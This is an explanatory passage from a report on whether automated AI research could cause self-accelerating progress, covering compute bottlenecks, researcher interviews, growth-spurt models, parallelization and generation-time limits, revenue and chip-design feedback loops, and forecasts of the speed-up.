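Davidson doubts that estimates from other industries apply to AI research. They range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which implies a maximum speed between 2x and 100x. These estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while full automation would change it by orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of faster or more talented ones. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as their company's best.

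Davidson also thinks a maximum speed-up below 10x is implausible, because unlimited superintelligent researchers could stop unpromising experiments early, test ideas on smaller models and optimise every part of the software. A washing machine factory offers far fewer such opportunities. He therefore thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. This is a judgement about what superintelligent researchers could do, and he acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a lower maximum.

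His strongest reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Both inputs double, so research effort doubles whatever the value of σ. The condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is then r > 1 again, and the objection no longer applies.

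The reply fails if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. A developer that doubles its efficiency can train a more capable model on the same chips, but an experiment at 1% of that model's size still takes as much computing power as before. Chan and colleagues note that efficiency gains alone would not remove the bottleneck in this case, because those gains apply equally to experiments and training.

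Davidson answers that the world's capacity for such large experiments has shrunk over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. If large experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. Recent growth rates fit his premise, with training runs growing 5x a year and the stock of AI chips 3.3x. At those rates, the number of experiments the world could run at a fixed fraction of the largest training run's size would fall by about a third every year.

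The historical record, however, is weaker evidence than it looks. Leading companies' computing power grew faster than the world's, so they may not have had to cut back on large experiments. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, while Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Estimates of algorithmic progress are also too imprecise to rule out a moderate slowdown.

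Researchers could avoid large experiments if small ones reliably predicted their results. Developers already use scaling laws to make such predictions. They train a series of small models, plot their errors against training compute on logarithmic scales, and extend the line to the size they intend to train. If researchers can learn what they need from runs a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed ability to extrapolate doesn't change the condition for explosive growth. It increases the number of experiments only once, while AI labour keeps growing. To keep relieving the bottleneck, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting large runs from ever smaller ones.

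Some methods show little of their value in small tests. One researcher interviewed by Forethought said that training on human feedback, which works for GPT-3 and GPT-4, might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. A team that tested it only on the smaller models could have abandoned it. Small runs can still reveal a trend if researchers compare several sizes. Gundlach and colleagues did this and found, without a large training run, that the transformer's advantage over older designs grows with scale. Comparing sizes works less well for an ability that small models lack altogether.

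Developers that copy others' ideas provide a rough test of whether knowledge can replace experiments. MiniMax and Z.ai can learn from the leaders which methods work, yet they too use most of their research compute for things other than final runs. Epoch AI concludes that borrowed ideas have not removed the cost of experiments. MiniMax devotes a larger share to final runs than OpenAI does, which would be expected if copying saved some experiments, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's.

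Some improvements, such as better tools around a finished model or additional training for a particular task that uses little compute, need few large experiments. Davidson argues that limited compute would prevent explosive growth only if it blocked all of these routes. He estimates a 10–40% chance that effective compute increases at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

### What AI researchers expect

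Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports on March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. Interviewers asked them to imagine that AI had replaced everyone at their company. Each employee would be replaced by 30 digital copies with the same skills, each thinking 30 times as fast, increasing labour 900-fold. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing as usual, and extra chips would run the copies.

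| Researcher | Normal time for a given amount of progress | Time in the scenario | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 10 or 30 years | 2, 4–5 or 10 years | 1.5–3x |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3x |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20x |
| 4 | 3 or 10 years | 0.3 or 3–4 years | 2.5–10x |
| 5 | 3 or 10 years | 1 or 1–2 years | 3–10x |

Most of them said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips.

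Under Cobb-Douglas with equal weights, a 900-fold labour uplift would make algorithms improve 30 times as fast. If algorithms contributed half of earlier progress, overall progress would be about 15 times as fast. Four of the five gave lower figures, which suggests they expected a somewhat tighter bottleneck than the formula implies. Part of the difference could instead arise because 30 copies of a researcher would duplicate some of one another's work, and because ideas would get harder to find over a decade or more.

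The researchers disagreed most about how much better they could use their existing chips. One thought that running experiments at smaller scales wherever possible would speed up the experimental part of a project by 5%, while another thought this would make that part ten times as fast. Estimates for eliminating all bugs ranged from a 5% gain to a fivefold one. One researcher said that competent people already choose experiments about as well as anyone could, but another suspected that a few experiments provide most of the value, so better selection could help a great deal.

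The interviews show that people who considered compute the main bottleneck could still expect progress to become several times faster. But five people from Forethought's professional networks are not a representative sample, and nobody has experienced a 900-fold increase in labour.

### Testing it directly

Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments would now be more informative than further analysis of historical data. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how many useful improvements each group finds. They also suggest testing how often algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and measuring how much software progress comes from better data. Testing algorithms in large runs would be the hardest to arrange, because only a few companies can afford a frontier training run.

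Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising both labour and compute across teams at an AI company. Because this would be expensive, they offer two cheaper options: using AI agents in place of the human researchers, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

However, doubling one input would reveal little about σ. With equal weights, twice the labour makes algorithms improve 1.33 times as fast if σ is 0.5 and 1.41 times as fast if σ is 1, a difference that a small trial could easily miss. With ten times the labour, the figures are 1.8 and 3.2. AI agents make a tenfold increase in labour affordable, though they may be worse than people at using scarce compute efficiently.

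Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned randomised trials, but in September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues still listed such a trial among the data they wanted. The closest published evidence comes from tests of AI agents. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), runs that used more of their compute budget scored higher, with a correlation of 0.55 across 312 runs when each combination of agent and model was compared only with itself. But the agents decided how much compute to use, and an agent may keep going because its search is going well, so the extra compute may not have caused the higher scores.

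*ResearchGym* (2026) found a weaker relationship. Agents made most of their gains early and usually stopped improving after about nine hours, when they spent more of their effort debugging and repeating similar experiments. That plateau reflects the agents' limitations at least as much as any limit on what compute can achieve.

*RSIGym* (2026) describes a test environment that would allow a cleaner comparison. The experimenter sets an agent's total budget and keeps everything else the same, while the agent decides how to divide the money among producing data, training models and evaluating them. Varying the budget would show how much a larger budget helps. To estimate σ, the experimenter would also have to vary AI labour separately from experimental compute.

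## What other limits apply, and what shape would growth take?

Even with plenty of chips for experiments, AI could speed up some parts of research and leave others as slow as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows again.

### How a growth spurt stalls

Suppose a developer trains a model by having it attempt tasks and then adjusting it according to the results. Both steps use compute, so their costs add up. If A₁ is the efficiency of adjusting the model and A₂ is the efficiency of generating the attempts, overall efficiency A is given by:

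1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose also that AI helps researchers improve only A₂. At the start, adjusting the model takes 10 units of compute and generating attempts takes 90. People alone would halve both amounts every year. With AI's help, the compute needed to generate attempts falls by a factor of 4 in the first year, 8 in the second, 16 in the third and 32 in the fourth.

| Year | Cost of adjusting the model | Cost of generating attempts | Total cost | Growth in overall efficiency |
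|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 90 | 100 | |
| 1 | 5 | 22.5 | 27.5 | 3.6x |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 5.2x |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0.18 | 1.4 | 3.7x |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.005 | 0.63 | 2.3x |

For two years this looks like a self-sustaining acceleration. By the fourth year, efficiency is growing little faster than the 2x that people alone would have achieved, although AI is improving its own part faster than ever. The lasting effect is a one-off gain of about tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues also consider the case in which A₁ doesn't improve at all, where efficiency would stop growing once it reached ten times its starting level.

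In the first year of this example, efficiency grows 1.9 times as fast as the baseline on a logarithmic scale, which is close to the speed-up METR found in Anthropic's capabilities. No one could tell from that year's figures that a stall was coming.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that take few resources to test, such as making a finished model run faster. They expect it to help less with new model designs, which take many resources to test. This would limit how much AI speeds up progress if future progress depends on new designs as much as past progress depended on the transformer.

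### Can AI take over the slow parts quickly enough?

A growth spurt need not stall if AI keeps taking over the parts that hold progress back. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli works out how quickly it would have to do so. The model divides AI research into many tasks and lets people concentrate on those that AI can't do. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output cannot exceed:

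L · (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

L is the number of human researchers, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ here describes how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. At the paper's central value for σ, 0.61, if people are still needed for half the tasks, the maximum output is about 6 times what they could produce alone. If they are needed for a tenth, it is about 370 times. Research can therefore keep accelerating without ever being fully automated, as long as the share of tasks that need people shrinks fast enough.

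Nobody has a complete list of research tasks from which to measure that share, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how fast it is shrinking. The calculation assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. It then uses the lengths of 96 METR tasks to estimate how much work lies beyond the horizon. Each time the horizon doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the work that still needs people. On the central estimate, the human share is shrinking about 3.5 times as fast as a self-sustaining acceleration requires. Tadepalli also ran the calculation 200,000 times, drawing each input at random from a plausible range, and the human share shrank fast enough in 85% of the runs.

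AI also has to use less compute to run. Otherwise, automating more tasks only spreads the same chips over more work. Efficiency improved fast enough to meet this condition in 56% of the draws, and both conditions held in 49%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability.

The calculation behind the 85% assumes that only a task's length makes it hard to automate, so the figure is less reassuring than it looks. AI could learn to do a month of programming before it can choose the next research project well, even though a researcher might make that choice in an afternoon. If AI remained unable to do a few such tasks however long the horizon grew, the human share would stop shrinking and the spurt would end. Chan and colleagues point out that there is no good evidence on which tasks will stay difficult or how much they would slow research.

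### Running short of data

Until recently, models learned mostly from internet text and from examples that experts wrote. Chan and colleagues expect a shortage of new text after 2028, based on a 2024 forecast. People may also struggle to write useful examples for a model that is already better than they are.

Developers can avoid both problems by training a model on its own attempts wherever a computer can check them. AI research suits this method unusually well because an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the result improved. Progress in biology may depend on experiments that take longer, cost more and produce less reliable results.

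How much a shortage would matter depends on where past gains came from, and researchers disagree. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". On that view, many gains that look like better algorithms came from better training material. Some of these gains are hard to repeat, because once a developer has filtered the poor documents out of a collection, filtering it again helps little. Material for post-training is easier to expand, and AI systems could help design the tasks later models practise on.

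Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of language models supports a more optimistic view. They argued that better algorithms had mostly allowed models to learn more from the same data. If that continues, progress in algorithms will make the available data go further. But the study predates today's heavier use of post-training.

A shortage of human text is therefore unlikely to stop AI from getting better at improving algorithms. It is more likely to hold back skills that AI can't practise with quick, reliable feedback.

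### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that AI needs to improve algorithms from the broad capabilities that make it useful in the wider economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. An AI system that keeps finding more efficient ways to train models could speed up the development of its successors even if none of them became better at running a business.

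Faster progress in algorithms would still improve broad capabilities somewhat. The size of the effect depends on how much broad capability each efficiency gain adds, and whether that amount falls over time. If algorithms improve twice as fast but each improvement adds half as much broad capability as before, broad capabilities grow no faster.

Many skills outside AI research are also easy to check, so a narrow acceleration would have no sharp boundary. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to extend to much of mathematics and software, with slower progress in messier fields. They consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration in all fields. METR's results fit that expectation so far. Its estimate that progress had doubled at Anthropic covered only well-specified tasks, and when models designed AI evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful.

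The gap could also weaken the feedback loop. If major new algorithms require judgement that models can't learn from quick checks, AI might exhaust the easier optimisations and then depend on people for the next breakthrough. But a narrow system might find that breakthrough while trying to raise its benchmark scores. Cunningham and colleagues' example is an algorithm that learns from little data and keeps updating the model while people use it. Such a discovery could quickly extend progress beyond narrow tasks.

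### Too many researchers at once

Full automation could give a developer millions of AI researchers, but there might not be enough useful work for all of them to do at once. The Jones model partly allows for this by setting λ below 1, but it has no maximum for how much adding researchers can speed up progress. If λ is 0.6, a thousand times as many researchers make progress 63 times as fast, and a million times as many make it about 4,000 times as fast.

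In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that there must be a limit at any given time to how much adding researchers can speed up progress, as in the earlier example of the robot factory. He proposes that useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the "parallelization technology", his term for methods of dividing up their work and putting it back together. If today's methods could make use of only ten times as many researchers, then with λ at 0.6, progress would be at most four times as fast, even if the developer had a million times as many researchers.

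What happens in the long run depends on how quickly the methods improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as AI labour grows, they never hold research back, and the usual condition for self-sustaining acceleration still applies.
- If they improve more slowly than that, but faster than the technology the research is meant to advance, growth still accelerates, though less sharply.
- If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

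One limit is that experiments contain steps that must happen in order. In a training run, each adjustment to the model starts from the result of the one before. More chips let a developer run more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment takes a technical advance, such as faster chips. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) that some problems in mathematical reasoning and physical simulation are also sequential, so running more calculations in parallel can't solve them efficiently.

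Researchers also have to avoid repeating one another's work and learn from one another's results, which today's AI agents often do badly. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* compared 180 arrangements of agents and found that adding agents often stopped helping, and could make the results worse if the arrangement didn't suit the task.

This evidence concerns current agents, and future ones may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies of a model can start with all the information the others have, without years of training, and can share code and experimental records. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together. AI could also speed up research without more copies if each copy became more intelligent. Developers might even train copies to approach problems differently from one another, although today's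 copies of the same model tend to share biases.

Hardly anyone has studied how quickly coordination methods improve, so Trammell doesn't conclude that this limit will necessarily delay an intelligence explosion. As one test, he suggests giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same amount of time to speed up the training of NanoGPT, the small model that METR used in its own experiment. The results would show at what group size extra agents start mostly duplicating work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

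### How much room is left?

Some improvements run out because there is little left to gain. Kernels are the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. Cunningham and colleagues note that if kernels are already 50% efficient, research can at most double their efficiency. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may have much further to go, so some parts of AI development reach this limit long before others.

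Progress so far reveals little about how close the overall limit is. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, illustrates this kind of growth with the logistic equation, in which K is the highest level that A can reach and k is the growth rate far below it:

Ȧ = kA − kA²/K

Dividing by A gives a growth rate of k(1 − A/K), where K is the maximum. The growth rate is 99% of its original value when A is a hundredth of the maximum, 90% when A is a tenth, and 50% when A is half. On a logarithmic chart, the line would look straight until the last few doublings.

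Ord also argues that AI could stop improving well before it reaches any ultimate limit on intelligence. For example, the best possible neural network might be much less capable than some other design running on the same chips, or the available training data might lack what a model needs to learn certain skills.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

The simplest models allow growth to become infinitely steep before any ceiling takes effect. If AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed, the Jones model becomes:

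Ȧ = c · A^(1+λ−β)

Ord uses the letter r for this exponent, 1 + λ − β, which differs from the returns to research effort, λ/β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, Ord's r is 1.1 and the returns to research effort are 1.2. Both equal 1 when λ equals β, so they give the same condition for acceleration.

When Ord's exponent exceeds 1, A reaches infinity at a definite date. On a chart, the curve approaches a vertical line, or vertical asymptote. Hardly anyone expects this to happen literally, but it is the standard mathematical picture of an intelligence explosion. Ord shows that growth can accelerate forever without an asymptote, as it does in this equation:

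Ȧ = A · log A

The growth rate, Ȧ/A, is log A, so it rises as A rises. The solution is A(t) = A₀^(e^t), where A₀ is the starting value, and it is finite at every t. If A starts at e (about 2.7) and t is in years, A reaches about 15 after one year, 1,600 after two and 530 million after three.

Whether growth has an asymptote depends on how long all the gains take together. If A improves at the rate f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the total time from the starting value to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A). For f(A) = A², starting from 1, the total is one year, so there is an asymptote at one year. For f(A) = A · log A, the total is infinite, so there is no asymptote.

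Ord suggests that this equation could arise if the number of AI researchers were proportional to A and each researcher's contribution grew with the logarithm of that number, because researchers learned from one another's discoveries. Ord acknowledges that this is a narrow case, which could easily fail to hold if problems got harder or researchers duplicated work. Accelerating growth without an asymptote becomes much more likely once the model includes generation time.

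### Why generation time matters

The equations above assume that every improvement, however small, helps immediately. In practice, AI researchers have to finish an improvement before they can benefit from it. If each generation takes three months, only four can finish in a year, and four finite gains add up to a finite total, however large each one is.

For example, suppose that each three-month generation adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A reaches 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3.3 million within 15 months. A grows very fast but remains finite after any number of generations. If the same improvement happened continuously, A would reach infinity within the first three months.

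An asymptote is possible only if generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough to keep their total finite. If successive generations took a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total time would grow without limit, so only a finite number could finish by any date. In the earlier example of Good's argument, infinitely many generations fitted into four years because each took three-quarters as long as the last. If no generation could take less than three months, only eight would fit into those four years.

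Ord thinks generation times will probably reach some minimum. If each generation then multiplies capability by the same factor, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. On a logarithmic chart, progress would start as the straight line that human research produces, then bend upwards as AI shortened each generation. It would straighten at a steeper slope once generations could get no shorter, and finally flatten as capability neared a ceiling.

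### What three-month training runs would allow

The most important fixed delay may be the main training run, which can take three months or more at the leading companies, according to Chan and colleagues. AI researchers who think faster don't shorten the run itself.

Developers can partly avoid this delay by improving a model after its main training run (pretraining), through further training or better tools. Ord notes that an AI system can redesign the software around a model in seconds, whereas developing a new generation of chipmaking machines takes decades. But the quickest updates change only a small part of what makes AI good at research, and Ord expects their benefits to run out soon if the underlying model stays the same. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far post-training can go.

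More efficient algorithms could also shorten the main training run. Suppose each generation makes training four times as efficient, and the developer uses one factor of two to halve the length of the run and the other to train a more capable model. If the first run takes 12 weeks, the next takes 6 and the one after that 3, so infinitely many runs would fit into 24 weeks. But researchers would have to find each fourfold improvement in half the time the last one took, and preparing data and testing the finished model would have to speed up just as much. If any necessary step stopped getting shorter, infinitely many runs could not fit into a finite time.

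Ord therefore suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. Growth figures alone can't show whether capability is heading for infinity within a finite time. If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and continued in this pattern, it would still be finite at every future date. Measurements of the feedback loop's current strength are also inconclusive, because that strength may change as AI improves.

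Even if a measure of AI capability reached infinity, that would not imply unlimited intelligence. An infinite METR time horizon, for example, would mean that a model never failed at the kinds of task in METR's tests, but the model might still lack creativity or be poor at learning from a few examples.

Growth without an asymptote could still be extremely fast. If each generation took three months and made algorithms ten times as efficient, efficiency would grow 10,000-fold in a year. At the historical rate of about 3x a year, the same gain would take more than eight years. Ord similarly argues that a simple tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of human-only progress every year, bringing many of the same dangers without changing the shape of the growth curve.

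## Could AI-driven investment and better chips add to the effect?

AI can also speed up its own progress by increasing the supply of computing power. Better models earn revenue that pays for more chips, and AI can help engineers design better chips and build them sooner. These two loops are slower than the software loop because they require new buildings and hardware. They matter mainly because they could strengthen the software loop if it is too weak to sustain itself.

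### Why software gains return sooner

In the revenue loop, a developer releases a better model, earns more from customers and spends the money on computing power. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this already happens at individual companies, even without large effects on the whole economy. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), data centres, including their chips, absorb most of the AI industry's capital spending and are probably the largest cost for companies that develop models.

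In the hardware loop, AI does some of the work of chip designers and manufacturers. Ord notes that Ray Solomonoff in 1985, and later Hans Moravec, wrote equations in which AI labour speeds up Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more powerful chips.

The delays in each loop differ greatly. These are rough, typical figures:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Adopt a software improvement | days to months |
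| Raise money or sign a contract for computing power | weeks to months |
| Manufacture a batch of an existing chip | 4–6 months |
| Build a large data centre | 1–3 years |
| Design a new chip and reach mass production | 2–4 years |
| Build a chip factory | 3–5 years |

AI can shorten design and planning, but it does much less to speed up construction or the hundreds of steps that turn a silicon wafer into chips. A software improvement requires none of these steps, because the developer can install it on chips it already owns.

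AI companies don't have to wait for revenue before expanding if investors fund them in advance. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single funding round, at a valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The company can then order chips based on expected sales, though it still has to wait for data centres to be built.

### How weak loops combine

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one sector helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth keeps accelerating if these feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, even if no single loop is strong enough to do so alone.

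To state the condition exactly, they put the links between sectors in a matrix, M. Each entry gives the percentage by which one sector's absolute speed of improvement rises when the level of a sector, either the same one or another, rises by 1%. Growth accelerates if:

ρ(M) > 1

Here ρ(M) is the dominant eigenvalue of M. For any such matrix, the loops multiply some mix of gains across the sectors by ρ(M) while keeping its proportions the same. For growth rates to rise, ρ(M) has to exceed 1, because a sector's percentage growth rate rises only if its speed of improvement rises by a larger percentage than its level.

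Take an invented example with two sectors, software and hardware.

| A 1% gain in | Speeds up software progress by | Speeds up hardware progress by |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Hardware | 0.3% | 0.8% |

If software doubles while hardware stays the same, software improves 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as fast in absolute terms. That is less than double, so its percentage growth rate falls by 13%. The same happens to hardware if it doubles alone. But if both double, each improves 2^1.1, or 2.14, times as fast, where the exponent is the eigenvalue, 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. Both percentage growth rates then rise by 7%.

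Two sectors that can't sustain an acceleration alone can do so together only if the product of the two cross-links exceeds the product of the amounts by which the sectors fall short of 1. That condition holds here, since 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 is more than 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If AI were less useful for chip design, so that 1% better software sped up hardware progress by only 0.1%, the first product would be 0.03, which is less than 0.04, and growth would slow. Better chips would still help software, but too little of the benefit would return to hardware.

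The eigenvalue shows whether growth accelerates, but not how soon anyone would notice. If software and hardware in the example each doubled in two years at first, their growth rates would take about 15 years to double.

### How much automation would it take?

In the economists' model, the answer depends on labour's share of the economy, how quickly research gets harder in each sector, and what share of tasks AI performs. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the same economists' column about the paper, reports that growth would become explosive if AI took over only 13% of tasks in every sector. Taking over 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate. The effect rises steeply near the threshold because each round of gains adds nearly as much as the last, as in the formula 1/(1 − s) for the research loop.

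Such a small share can be enough because the supply of AI workers grows in several ways at once. Better software lets each chip run more of them, better chips provide more computing power per dollar, and higher output pays for more chips. Returns to research have also diminished much more slowly in hardware than in other fields. In the model, automating a task in hardware research therefore contributes several times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods.

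The 13% figure depends on the generous assumption that tasks only people can do won't become bottlenecks. The model builds this in by combining human and AI tasks with a Cobb-Douglas formula. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, but show that AI could overcome them by taking over new tasks quickly enough.

Nobody has measured how close the economy is to the 13% threshold, which applies to every sector, including chip factories. Claude's 26% share of Anthropic's research and development does not show that the economy has passed it, because that work is done at one company and still involves human supervision.

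In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere, and output reaches infinity within six years. It leaves out the bottlenecks. The economists also warn that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to reach infinite output. One of them, Anton Korinek, now works at the Anthropic Institute, but he did this research at the University of Virginia.

### How strong is the revenue loop?

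The research loop alone had an estimated strength, s, of 0.23 to 0.56, below the 1 needed for it to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues show that revenue adds two more terms to s, one from buying training compute and data, and the other from buying compute for experiments and AI workers.

A rough calculation shows how much revenue would have to respond. Let y be the percentage by which revenue rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Suppose compute has a weight of 0.45 in research effort, as Greenblatt assumes, and ignore data. The condition becomes:

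s + y + 0.45y > 1

Depending on the estimate of s, y must exceed a threshold between 0.30 and 0.53, which means each doubling of effective compute has to raise revenue by more than about 23–45%.

AI companies appear to meet this condition easily. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024 and 4.7x in 2025. If effective compute grew 12x in 2025, revenue grew about 0.62% for every 1% increase in effective compute.

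But that ratio probably overstates how much model improvements raise revenue, because customers are still adopting abilities that models have had for some time, and a company can also grow by taking customers from rivals. Even the speed-up in combined revenue may reflect Anthropic's growing share of the total. Todd points out that OpenAI had been growing 3–4x a year and Anthropic 10x, so the total would grow faster over time even if neither company sped up.

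The condition also assumes that chips don't get more expensive as companies buy more of them. The price of computing power used to fall by about 30% a year, but Todd found that it rose by 30% over four months in early 2026. At the higher price, a company that doubles its spending gets only 1.5 times as much computing power.

The revenue loop looks much weaker for the economy as a whole, where output means GDP. Each doubling of effective compute would have to raise GDP by 23–45%, and nothing like that has happened. A single company's revenue loop can be strong while customers shift spending towards AI, but AI revenue cannot outgrow the economy for long unless AI makes the economy grow faster.

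### Signs of slowing and strain

Anthropic's revenue is still growing very fast, but more slowly than in early 2026. It rose 12-fold in 2025 (Dina, 2026, *'We must pay Google the difference'*) and then roughly tripled in the first three months of 2026. By the third quarter growth had slowed, and the company returned to an operating loss on revenue of $17 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

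Revenue picked up in October. TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026) reports that Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue converted to a yearly figure) rose by $10 billion in a month to $81 billion. At that pace, it would grow almost 5x in a year. One month is weak evidence of a trend, and Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate*, notes that the company warned in its own filing that growth might slow sharply.

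Anthropic has committed to spend far more than it earns. Its September prospectus listed $518 billion in commitments for computing power, most of which it could not cancel. By November, its purchase commitments and leases came to $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing power and related infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The two totals may not cover the same kinds of contract. The company expects to incur $451.6 billion of the November total by the end of 2030, or more than $100 billion a year.

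If revenue keeps growing at October's pace, Anthropic will soon earn enough to cover those payments. If revenue stalls at $81 billion a year, the company will need outside money even before it pays its staff. The contracts also weaken the link between revenue and compute for several years. Anthropic has to pay for the capacity even if sales disappoint, so its computing power could keep growing for a while after the revenue loop stops working.

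Anthropic's $42 billion loss in 2025 is a poor measure of this strain because $34 billion of it was an accounting charge.

### What AI has done for chip design

Google has documented some of the clearest examples of AI's contributions to chip design. In 2021, its researchers described a system, later named AlphaChip, that learned to arrange a chip's large blocks in hours, a job that could take engineers months. Google has used its layouts in several generations of its own AI chips, though other researchers dispute whether the method beats good conventional software. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models, had found a way to simplify an arithmetic circuit, and Google included the change in an upcoming chip.

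These are improvements to single steps in a long process. They don't show that AI has substantially shortened the time between starting a design and delivering the chips.

Even a large improvement in chip design would have a modest effect at first. If the price of computing power falls by 30% a year, the same money buys 1.43 times as much each year. Suppose effective compute grows 12x a year, including this gain, and AI then doubles the pace of chip improvement while spending grows as before. Effective compute would grow about 17x a year, which is only 14% faster on a logarithmic scale. Cheaper compute for experiments would add somewhat to this growth. But the benefit could last longer than many software gains if hardware research continues to face weaker diminishing returns than software research.

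### How to count compute bought with AI revenue

Compute bought with AI revenue is human investment in the sense that people decide to buy it. It is also an effect of AI, because without AI products there would be less money to spend. Any estimate of how fast capabilities would grow from human investment alone therefore depends on how much of this compute it includes.

Suppose a company's effective compute grows by four doublings a year, two from training compute and two from algorithms. If people did all the research, algorithms would improve by only one doubling. The company's models would then be somewhat worse and earn less, so training compute would grow by 1.75 doublings. With no AI revenue at all, it would grow by one. The same company then has three possible progress multipliers for capabilities:

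| Training compute included in the baseline | Baseline growth, in doublings per year | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the company bought | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1.3x |
| What it would have bought if people did all the research | 1.75 + 1 = 2.75 | 1.5x |
| What it would have bought without AI revenue | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2x |

With less money, the company would also run fewer experiments, so algorithms might improve by less than one doubling. That would lower the second and third baselines further and raise their multipliers.

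A multiplier of 2 overstates the effect of AI-assisted research because it also counts money the company would have earned anyway. Phone makers use revenue from one phone to develop the next, although phones do none of the research. The 1.5x figure includes the full effect of using AI in research, including the extra revenue from better models, but nobody can observe how much a company would have earned with worse ones. Counting all purchased compute as human investment avoids having to guess this and isolates AI's direct contribution to research, but it understates AI's total effect.

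This choice could change how much of Anthropic's acceleration is attributed to AI. Tadepalli's calculation, which brought AI's share below half, does not count the extra experiment compute as AI's contribution. If Anthropic paid for that compute with revenue from Claude, excluding that revenue from the baseline would return the compute's contribution to AI's share, even though Claude had done no more of the research.

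Money from investors is even harder to classify. The $65 billion that Anthropic raised came from people, but many of them presumably invested because they expected AI to earn it back.

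## How large a speed-up do the forecasts give?

Forecasts of what fully automated research would do range from roughly doubling the pace of AI progress to producing more than ten years of progress in one year. The range comes partly from disagreement and partly from forecasters measuring different things. Some count software alone, while others include growth in computing power. If software supplied half of past progress, a fivefold speed-up in software is a threefold speed-up overall. A forecast may also describe either the month in which AI takes over the research or a point a year later, when AI researchers have become much better than people.

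### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden's 2025 model for Forethought starts when AI can replace every researcher at a leading company. It assumes that 30 equally skilled AI systems, working 30 times as fast, replace each researcher. It also assumes that the company adds no more chips and doesn't pause to check whether the new systems are safe. The model draws its inputs at random from wide ranges, and three of those inputs affect the results most.

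| Input | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress, compared with 2020–2024 | 2–32x | 8x |
| Returns to research effort, r | 0.4–3.6 | 1.2 |
| Efficiency gain still possible before software reaches its limit | 10^6 to 10^16 | |

This r already accounts for the fixed supply of chips, so progress accelerates after the initial jump whenever r exceeds 1. Davidson and Houlden put the chance of that at about 60%. The figure follows from the range they chose for r, 0.4 to 3.6, because 58% of that range lies above 1 on a logarithmic scale.

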